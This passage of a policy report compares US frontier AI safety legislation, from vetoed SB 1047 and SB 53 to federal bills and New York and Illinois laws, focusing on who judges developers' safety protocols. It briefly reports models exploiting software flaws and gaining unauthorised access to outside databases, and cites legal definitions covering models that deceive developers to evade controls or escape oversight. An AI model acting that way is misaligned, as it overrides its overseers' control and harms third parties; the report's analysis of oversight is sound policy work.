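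A developer that wanted to release a model would have run the government's evaluation itself and sent the findings to the office. The Under Secretary would then have decided whether to open a review. Officials would have used a standard scoring guide to judge whether the developer had done enough to reduce the risks, and could have asked for more material. They would have had 90 days from accepting the developer's notice to finish. If the safeguards were insufficient, the Under Secretary could have prohibited the release, but would have had to explain why. The developer could have asked for another review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, each with its own 90-day limit.

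The bill had no express rule for cases where the office did not respond. It banned the release of a model that the Under Secretary had prohibited, but it did not require developers to wait during a review. Read literally, it allowed a developer to release a model the day after submitting its findings, unless later regulations on timing prevented this. The office could perhaps have stopped further access to a model on the developer's servers by prohibiting it after release, but this would have achieved little if the weights had already been published.

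Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison. For other violations, the office could impose fines of up to $1 million a day.

Under S. 5616, officials would have decided whether a week was long enough to test a filter, and the developer's own protocol would have had no legal role. The bill therefore combined government-written standards with a veto over individual models, and was not a form of enforced self-regulation. Its scope was also narrow. The evaluation could cover only the listed weapons and cyber threats, so it could test a model's tendency to escape human control only where that created a cyber risk. The veto did not apply to a model that its developer kept in-house.

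### The Senate draft of September 2026

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a stricter limit on releases in 2025. Their bill would have banned the release of a covered model unless the developer complied with a testing programme at the Energy Department. Developers would have had to take part in the tests, but their models would not have had to pass. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the penalty was at least $1 million a day, whereas S. 5616 had set that figure as a maximum.

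Interest in a federal law grew sharply in September 2026, after a summer of incidents with AI agents. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report about a draft that Senate negotiators were discussing. The draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws.

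A duty of care is a general obligation to take reasonable precautions, and courts usually decide after an accident whether a company met it. The power to block would have let officials act sooner. Neither would have required a regulator to approve a developer's protocol. Overriding state laws might have removed the duty in California and New York to publish one.

Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported on 15 September that Hawley and Blumenthal were urging congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill. In its letter the next day, ARI's coalition asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards. On 24 September, Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, described a Senate measure under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements, an approach closer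 to California's.

By early December the main proposals had changed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier AI bills: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. The September draft is not among them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable political shift.

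### The SAFE AI Act: government standards and resident evaluators

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) and Don Beyer (a Virginia Democrat) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed. The bill would require developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work".

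Hashim and colleagues report that the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Testing before internal use would close the gap that S. 5616 left. Having evaluators on site might also shorten the wait after a model is finished, since they could start work before then.

Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Unless the Secretary did so, a developer whose model had been tested and met the standards could ordinarily release it without the Secretary's consent. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency powers, and the draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

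The SAFE AI Act is therefore mainly a system of government-written standards. One part is closer to Braithwaite's model. It would let CAISI require a company to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them, and keep to them. If CAISI could also reject a limit as too loose, the company would be writing its own rule, subject to approval, and would face legal penalties for breaking it. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

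The main weakness they identify is delay. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, developers would not have to meet most of its requirements until the middle of 2028. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so the delay could change.

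### The MONITOR Act: licences for models

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. His press release presented it as oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous" AI development. In September he had called for independent monitors inside AI companies and for a law requiring them everywhere. The bill relies on independent verification organisations. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime for advanced models, in which a developer needs approval before each release.

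Of the three bills described here, this one most clearly makes approval a condition of going ahead. But each licence would cover one model, however good the developer's protocol was. Unless the law counted a missed deadline as consent, the model would stay off the market if the agency did nothing, the opposite of what would happen under S. 5616. Hashim and colleagues' comparison doesn't give decision deadlines or penalty sizes for either MONITOR or SAFE.

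Hashim and colleagues add that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The administration's scheme for seeing models before release is officially voluntary, but by August 2026 senators were worried about how officials were restricting access to advanced models. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026), they asked what public process and standards the administration used, or intended to use, to decide that a model was risky enough to restrict. They argued that clear standards would preserve companies' incentive to build trusted American models while letting the government act quickly against real risks. A licensing statute could require officials to publish the standard they apply and give reasons when they refuse a model, as S. 5616 would have done.

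## What California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required

None of the April, June and August 2024 versions of California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, required a public body to approve a developer's safety protocol. Early drafts included certifications and a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, but developers would have certified their own compliance. Later drafts added a board, which would have approved the state's regulations and guidance. These provisions help explain why people often remember the bill as an earlier attempt at government approval. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*, for example, described the original bill as a regime "to certify models compliant" with safety regulations.

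Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and amendments later limited it to those whose training compute cost over $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

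### The spring version: filing with a new state office

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as it stood on 16 April, would have required a developer to write a protocol before it began training a covered model. Following the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not have a hazardous capability or that safeguards would prevent critical harm. The protocol had to name specific tests and the results that would be good enough. A developer would have been exempt from these duties if it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in advance, for instance because the model would be weaker than one already known to lack them. The developer would have made that judgement itself and certified its reasons to the state.

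The developer would have had to send its protocol to the Frontier Model Division, a proposed office in the state's Department of Technology. The Division could not have rejected the protocol, and the developer could have started training without waiting for a reply. Each year, a senior officer would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying with the law. The Division would have reviewed these certifications, published a summary of its findings and advised the Attorney General about possible violations.

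The bill would have let only the Attorney General sue a developer over an inadequate protocol. The Attorney General could sue before any accident, because a protocol that failed to provide reasonable assurance was already a violation. The court could impose a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, or up to 30 per cent for a later violation. It could issue injunctions, which are orders to do something or stop doing it, only after harm or when a threat was imminent. If a developer planned to test its filter for only a week, the Attorney General could have sought a fine as soon as training began, but would have struggled to get an order for a longer test.

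The Division would have had more influence over the standard for protocols than over any particular protocol. Developers would have had to implement its guidance, and their protocols would have had to meet any further criteria it set. If it had called for month-long filter tests, a developer that planned week-long tests would have been breaking the law. The state would still have had to go to court to enforce these rules.

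Some of the bill's supporters thought this was too weak. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's (2024) analysis of a slightly earlier draft quoted the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, objecting to companies "grading their own homework". The institute wanted the Division either to audit developers or to certify independent auditors. The committee itself suggested giving the Division and the Attorney General a larger role.

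SB 1047 came closest to requiring approval in its June version. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described it, from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Division before using or releasing a model. The protocol still had to provide reasonable assurance, so an auditor who thought a week was too short could presumably have delayed the release by withholding the certificate. However, the auditor would have been a third party rather than the regulator, and the certificate would have covered a particular model. The committee insisted that the bill created no "state-sponsored licensing regime".

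### The August version: publication and a duty of reasonable care

The California Legislature passed the final text on 28 and 29 August, without the Division or the certificate. The bill would still have required developers to write a protocol before training, follow it as written and review it every year. They would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full one on request. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning about them.

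The final bill dropped the penalty of perjury but would still have required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The developer would have had to submit it to the Attorney General, who could have sued the developer for violations. The statement would have had to assess the risk that following the developer's protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm. The first statement would not have been due until 30 days after the model's first use or release.

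The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The board would have had to approve the state's safety guidance, auditor requirements and updates to the computing threshold. It would have had no role in reviewing developers' safety protocols, and developers would only have had to "consider" the guidance.

SB 1047 would have required developers to do more than follow their own safety protocols. A protocol would have had to describe protections that satisfied the developer's duty to take reasonable care, and the developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer that followed its protocol could therefore still have broken the law if the tests in it were useless.

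As in the spring version, the Attorney General would have enforced the bill. Penalties now required a violation that had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation was limited to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power. The court could also award damages. Injunctions no longer required harm or an imminent threat.

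Commentators sometimes missed this last change. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) said that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred, which was roughly right for penalties but wrong for injunctions. Injunctions would still have been hard to get. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained that existing California law allows them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. An Attorney General who read the full protocol and thought a week was too short could have asked a court to order a better test before release. The Attorney General would have needed to show that the weak test broke the law and that it threatened serious harm.

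### How a court would judge a protocol

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation, and notes that AI developers already owed this duty. Under the bill, courts applying the standard to a frontier model would have considered several factors, none of them conclusive. These were the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with other developers' protocols for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

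If an attacker had got past the filter and used the model to build a weapon, the court would have asked why the developer had tested for only a week and whether anyone had warned that this was too short. The developer would have had trouble defending its choice if rivals with similar models tested for a month. If they all tested for a week, it would have had a better defence, but the court could still have decided that the whole industry had been careless. The comparison with rivals would have given each developer a reason to keep up with the best protocols.

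The Attorney General could also have acted before anyone was hurt. If an incident report showed that users were already getting past the filter, the state could have argued that the threat was imminent and sought a penalty and an order to suspend access until the developer fixed the problem.

Prior approval requires a developer to persuade an official before it can proceed. SB 1047 would instead have required the Attorney General to persuade a judge that the developer's testing was inadequate, and the developer could have proceeded in the meantime. If the state had lacked staff or missed the problem, the model would have been released.

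A court ruling after an accident has better evidence than a regulator reading a protocol in advance. The regulator has to predict whether the safeguards will be enough, whereas the court knows that one failed and can examine how, though it still has to judge the developer by what the company could reasonably have known at the time. Because a ruling comes too late to prevent the accident, the bill relied on the threat of a lawsuit to make developers write better protocols beforehand. That threat is weaker for a company that doubts the danger. Developers would also have had less certainty than under an approval system, since nobody could have told them before release that their safeguards were enough.

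### Why legislators removed the Division

Calvin wrote that the bill's author dropped the Division because stakeholders worried about "excessive institutional overhead". Its most important tasks, which were updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors, moved to the existing Government Operations Agency.

Anthropic (2024) had made a more fundamental objection in a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. It argued that the state should not decide what belonged in a protocol, because nobody yet knew what worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on the company's first protocol and still found many ambiguities when they applied it to a product launch. Anthropic warned that a new agency with no experience of building frontier models might choose the wrong measures, and that a broad, vague mandate would let the agency's opinions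 or political agenda affect the whole industry.

Anthropic proposed letting each company decide what its safety protocol contained, as long as it published the protocol. Before any harm occurred, the state would act mainly against companies that had no protocol, failed to implement the one they had, or lied about it. It could also act against imminent catastrophic risks. If a defect in a company's protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. Anthropic argued that the Division would have nothing important left to do, because the state would no longer enforce standards in advance.

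The amendments of 15 August adopted much of this plan, including narrower penalties and using the quality of a developer's protocol to judge whether it had taken reasonable care. Brookings thought the loss of enforcement before harm made the bill significantly less protective. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called the amended bill about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and said the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs. It still worried about injunctions before harm and about auditors having to apply the vague phrase "reasonable care", although developers would not have to adopt the auditors' recommendations.

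In its August letter, Anthropic also conceded that if the law required only transparency, companies could announce very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval, which supports the case for having someone check protocols. Anthropic wanted liability, insurance or private regulators to give companies a stronger incentive. It added that prescriptive rules might make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two or three years (August 2026 to August 2027).

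### The dispute over the protocol duty

Supporters emphasised how little the bill required. In August 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. It noted that developers would assess their own risks and would not need permission to train or release a model. Large developers had already volunteered for many of the same measures, which the bill would make compulsory. Anthropic's August letter added that some companies still had no protocol and that nothing stopped the others from making misleading statements about theirs.

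Several objections to the bill rested on misreadings. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that an early draft required developers to show a model was safe before training it, which they could not do without training it first. The Senate committee replied that a developer only had to determine whether it could rule out the danger, and could proceed with precautions if it could not. Researchers at Caltech argued that nobody could guarantee the safety of every use of a model. Brookings answered that the bill required only reasonable assurance, which the text expressly distinguished from certainty. Some critics also warned that developers could be jailed for perjury over honest mistakes, but perjury requires knowingly making a false statement.

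A better objection was that the science was too immature to support a legal duty. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, called the requirements "premature". The Chamber's coalition wanted California to wait for standards from the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that later became CAISI. Anthropic thought the rules should be flexible because the science was immature, and that a duty to write protocols would push companies to do the missing research. Letting developers choose their own tests answers much of the complaint about rigid rules, but it leaves developers and judges without a way to decide which tests are good enough.

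Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Kohler reports that they and industry associations objected to regulating how companies develop models instead of regulating harmful uses. OpenAI also argued that the federal government should handle national security risks.

### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules that were based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading and that could keep pace with the technology.

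None of these objections concerned who should judge a protocol. Newsom wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted", that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences.

Wiener replied that the governor was criticising the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and complained that the governor's office had not offered this input while legislators could still change the text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. This describes the paperwork fairly but leaves out the duty of reasonable care, the part of the bill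 that would have let a court reject a policy as too weak.

Newsom was right that the bill would have missed a dangerous model that was cheap to train. Starting in 2027, the Government Operations Agency could have changed the computing threshold, but only the Legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost threshold. That gap was a reason to cover more models, but a weak reason to leave the largest ones unregulated. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold. He also objected that SB 1047 ignored the setting in which an AI system is used. That objection makes more sense for a system that helps doctors or judges than for one that might help a customer make a weapon, since the customer could get that help from an ordinary chatbot.

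Of the five roles a government can take, the bill Newsom vetoed comes closest to requiring developers to publish their protocols and follow them. It went further than SB 53 because the Attorney General could have challenged a protocol even if the developer had followed it fully. The April version was closer to requiring developers to file their protocols with a regulator, but the Division could not issue corrective orders. The June version added something like a licensed private verifier with a veto over releases. To make the April version an approval regime, legislators would have had to let the Division reject a protocol and make developers wait for its decision before training.

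## The case for mandatory publication, and the state laws that adopted it

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on what California should do instead. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which described the spirit of its proposals as "trust but verify". Scott Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) treats them as parts of what looks like a coordinated set.

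All three laws require the largest frontier developers to publish a safety protocol and follow it, but none requires them to wait for approval. Supporters argue that nobody yet knows what an adequate protocol looks like and that publication will help people find out. They also argue that the arrangement needs few officials and that legislatures can tighten the law once they know more.

### Why publish instead of approve

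In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may entrench policies that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their solution is a law that generates evidence. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, they are trusted to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims.

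One argument for requiring publication instead of approval is that approval could lock immature practices into law. If an official approves a protocol with a week-long filter test, other developers will treat a week as the accepted length, and the first developer will need permission to try something else. If researchers later discover that the attackers' skill matters much more than the test's length, the industry will have settled on the wrong test. Anthropic made a similar complaint in 2024 about SB 1047's proposed Frontier Model Division.

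But approval need not make every developer do the same thing. In Braithwaite's model each company proposes its own rules, so a regulator could approve a week-long test at one developer and something quite different at another, and have both approvals expire after a year. Publication can entrench poor practice too, because a cautious company will copy whatever its rivals have published. Requiring a useless test is also a less serious mistake than relying on one. The requirement wastes a developer's time and may displace a better test, whereas a developer that relies on a useless test may release a dangerous model.

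Singer and colleagues report that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These incidents make it harder to argue that governments should do nothing. They provide much less evidence about which precautions work, so a supporter of publication can still think that requiring approval is premature.

The second argument is that publication produces evidence that private review would not. METR could compare twelve protocols because the companies had put them online. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* contrasts California's public frameworks with a system in which companies submit them privately to regulators. Publication lets researchers, journalists and rival companies look for weaknesses in a protocol, not only the regulator. A legal duty to publish also makes the documents more reliable, because a company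 risks a penalty if it says it tested a filter for a week but stopped after two days.

It is less certain that the published documents will be worth reading. Brookings asks whether they will "drift toward boilerplate", and companies have a reason to let this happen because the law penalizes them for breaking commitments but not for making vague ones. Even a reader who finds a serious weakness cannot make the developer fix it. The law firm Akerman describes this approach as "buyer beware". That works tolerably well for products that mainly endanger their buyers, but most of the people who might die in a biological attack planned with a model's help would not be the developer's customers and could not protect themselves by choosing a different chatbot.

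Publication also needs little from the government. No official has to read a protocol before the developer can act on it, so a shortage of experts does not delay releases. SB 53 gives its main tasks to the Attorney General, the Office of Emergency Services and the Department of Technology, all of which already existed.

Much of this saving comes from leaving out the judgement of whether a protocol is adequate. Outsiders then have to make that judgement with less information and no authority. Checking whether a developer followed its protocol also takes skill, because the Attorney General's lawyers would need someone who can read test logs to find out whether a test had been cut short. Singer and colleagues accept that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The state can attract some of the people it needs. Michael Chen, one of the Carnegie authors, now works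 at the Office of Emergency Services. But another author has joined Anthropic, and a member of the project's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires any company that trains a model above the computing threshold to publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading people about catastrophic risk. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also have a protocol, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies are in this group, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

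California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. A company must describe how it sets capability thresholds, what protections it adds when a model may pose a catastrophic risk, how it reviews those protections before release or extensive internal use, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also explain how it secures unreleased model weights, responds to incidents, makes sure its staff carry out the framework, and manages the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Finally, it must describe how it uses national, international and industry standards, and how it updates the framework.

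The statute requires a company only to describe how it "approaches" each subject. A July 2025 draft would have required "specific detail" about testing procedures and about how far outsiders could reproduce the company's assessments, but it too set no standard for the answers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing that month, developers simply had to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks. The statute requires only a description of the company's approach to independent assessments, although Brookings says that frameworks must include them. A company could perhaps satisfy this item by writing that it uses no outside assessors.

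Once a company has published its framework, it must "comply with" it and review it at least once a year.

In the summary of risk assessments published with each new model, a large developer must state how far outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to carry out the framework. The developer must describe and justify any redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could ask for the original later.

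The ban on false statements covers more than the framework. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must keep the summaries confidential.

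Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. If a model deceives its developer to evade controls, that counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's database without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer, the break-in would normally fall outside the definition, although Singer and colleagues treat unauthorised access as one of the serious dangers that have now appeared.

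The law also protects employees who work on these risks. A company may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a company fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about risk or breaks its own framework. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) considers the maximum of $1 million per violation high enough to encourage compliance. For the smallest company that the main duties cover, with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2 per cent of a year's sales. The total penalty would depend on how many violations a court found in a single skipped test. A large company might worry more about publicity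 or what its internal documents would show in a lawsuit.

### What legislators removed

SB 53 became weaker as it passed through the Legislature. The same Assembly committee's analysis for a September hearing, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold for the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million. The bill kept whistleblower protections for employees but dropped them for contractors. Developers would no longer have to publish assessments of internal use, which became confidential summaries.

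Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to write regulations, which was limited to determining which developers the law would cover. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the Department of Technology now recommends changes to the definitions, and the Legislature decides whether to adopt them.

The most important loss was probably the yearly independent audit of whether developers followed their own protocols. The committee had proposed starting audits in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. Without them, outsiders have no routine way to verify that developers follow their protocols, although the law's supporters describe it as "trust but verify". The Attorney General has to rely on employees, contradictions in published documents and information that emerges after an accident.

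The deleted provisions would have helped the state detect when developers broke their promises and made doing so more expensive, but none would have let an official reject a weak protocol.

### How a weak protocol can be lawful

Suppose a large developer promises to test a model's filter for a week, does so, and accurately reports that the model passed. Even if outside researchers then show that competent attackers usually need about ten days to defeat such a filter, the developer has not violated SB 53 and can keep using the same test.

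An employee who believes that the week-long test leaves the public in specific and substantial danger can tell the Attorney General without losing her job. But the Attorney General could sue only over a violation. If the test fell short of reasonable care, that would have been a violation under SB 1047, but it is not one under SB 53. Victims might be able to sue for negligence after an attack.

The ban on false statements offers one indirect way to challenge a weak test. If the company announced that its filter kept catastrophic risk low after its own testers had warned that a week of testing was too short, the announcement might be misleading. The case would depend on what the company knew and whether its statement was reasonable, so a developer that sincerely and reasonably believed the filter would work would have a good defence even if the filter failed. A company can reduce its legal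 risk by testing more thoroughly, but also by making fewer claims about what its tests show.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Attorney General could have used that ban to challenge a weak safeguard even if the developer had followed its protocol. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only if legislators amended it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes in *The new frontier* how the amendment brought New York into line with California within months.

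The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the whole act. It removes the ban on unreasonable risk, cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they were, and contains no audit requirement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that an earlier version required audits, and that this requirement was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence.

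New York's law kept some advantages over California's. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, which leaves less room for generalities. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law at the developers' expense and can write rules to implement it. The law lets the office consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. If it did, officials might be able to insist on more detail, but the law gives them no express power to send a framework back because its safeguards are too weak. The law also lacks California's special protections for whistleblowers.

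Illinois added the audit that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. NYU Stern describes fierce lobbying against it by technology companies, though not by Anthropic or OpenAI. From 1 January 2028, the act will require large developers to have a framework and to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which leaves some of the conflict of interest that Lorica warned about in credit rating agencies.

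The auditor can see the unredacted framework and other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. For security, the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, so state officials may know less about the developer than the auditor does.

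In the filter example, an Illinois auditor would check that the developer had run the test, that it had lasted a week and that the model had passed. The act asks the auditor to assess compliance and recommend how to improve it. The act does not forbid the auditor to add that a week is too short, but the developer could ignore that comment. Because audits are yearly, the audit might also take place months after the release.

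An audit could still help enforcement considerably. If auditors found that the developer had skipped the test, the Attorney General would have evidence of a violation that outsiders would probably never have discovered.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the elements the three laws share. The laws differ mainly in how the state learns what developers are doing.

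| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the protocol | The public | The public; a state office may consider requiring a copy | The public; the auditor sees the unredacted text |
| Who can require a stronger protocol | Nobody | Nobody expressly | Nobody |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028, on compliance |
| Deadline for reporting most critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
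| Maximum penalty for breaking the protocol | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Whether the laws will become stricter

The argument for publication relies a great deal on the promise that legislatures can tighten these laws later, because that makes the lack of a judgement about the protocols' adequacy temporary. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to improve reporting of serious incidents and to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

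Illinois offers some support for this optimism. Less than a year after California enacted a law without audits, Illinois built on its text and added an audit requirement, starting two years earlier than California had considered. But New York dropped its ban on unreasonable risk before its law took effect. States have found it easier to agree on checking whether developers keep their safety promises than on what those promises must achieve.

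SB 53 does not require California to take the next step. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of which models and companies it covers every year from 2027. Officials in New York and Illinois have a broader task. Their yearly reports, which start in 2028 and 2029 respectively, must include any updates they recommend to the law as a whole.

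Anthropic had given two dates by which it thought prescriptive rules might make sense, and the earlier, August 2026, has passed. Supporters of publication who still think regulator approval is premature should be able to say what evidence would change their minds. Otherwise, they could go on calling it premature indefinitely.

The laws may also produce less of that evidence than their supporters hope. Published frameworks and release summaries will show what developers say they do. To judge whether the developers' tests are good enough, a legislature would also need to know about near misses, such as a stolen model that nobody misused or an attacker who got past a filter but never built a weapon. None of the three states requires developers to report either event as a critical safety incident.

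## Designs between approval and publication

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 fall between the state publication laws and an approval regime. Under these proposals, somebody with authority judges the developer's precautions, but the developer does not normally have to wait for the decision.

The designs differ in who judges the protocol, whether the judge assesses its adequacy or only the developer's adherence to it, when the judgement comes, what happens if the judge says nothing, and what the judge can do about a bad protocol.

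### Who judges

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give the main job of judging developers' safety protocols to private verifiers (IVOs), licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a firm that wants a licence must submit a plan explaining how it will judge a developer's protocol, prescribe corrections and check that they happen, and keep its methods up to date with new models. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the firm is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.

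The bill therefore keeps government approval but applies it to the verifier's methods instead of the developer's protocol. An official would decide whether a verifier has a sound way of judging filter tests, and the verifier would then use it to decide whether a client's week-long test is long enough.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers this flexibility the bill's greatest virtue. He expects former AI company engineers, insurance specialists and experts from AI safety institutes to set up verifiers. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, likes the bill because it sets one public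 standard, lets competing verifiers improve their methods, and lets the government revoke licences.

Competition also creates the design's main weakness, because each developer chooses its own verifier. King argues that no developer will want one with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. A developer in a hurry will not want one known to be strict either. The bill forbids result-dependent fees for the separate auditors who check adherence, but for IVOs it leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. Even a fixed fee gives a verifier a reason to please its client. Only a handful of developers are very large, so a verifier that lost one might lose most of its income.

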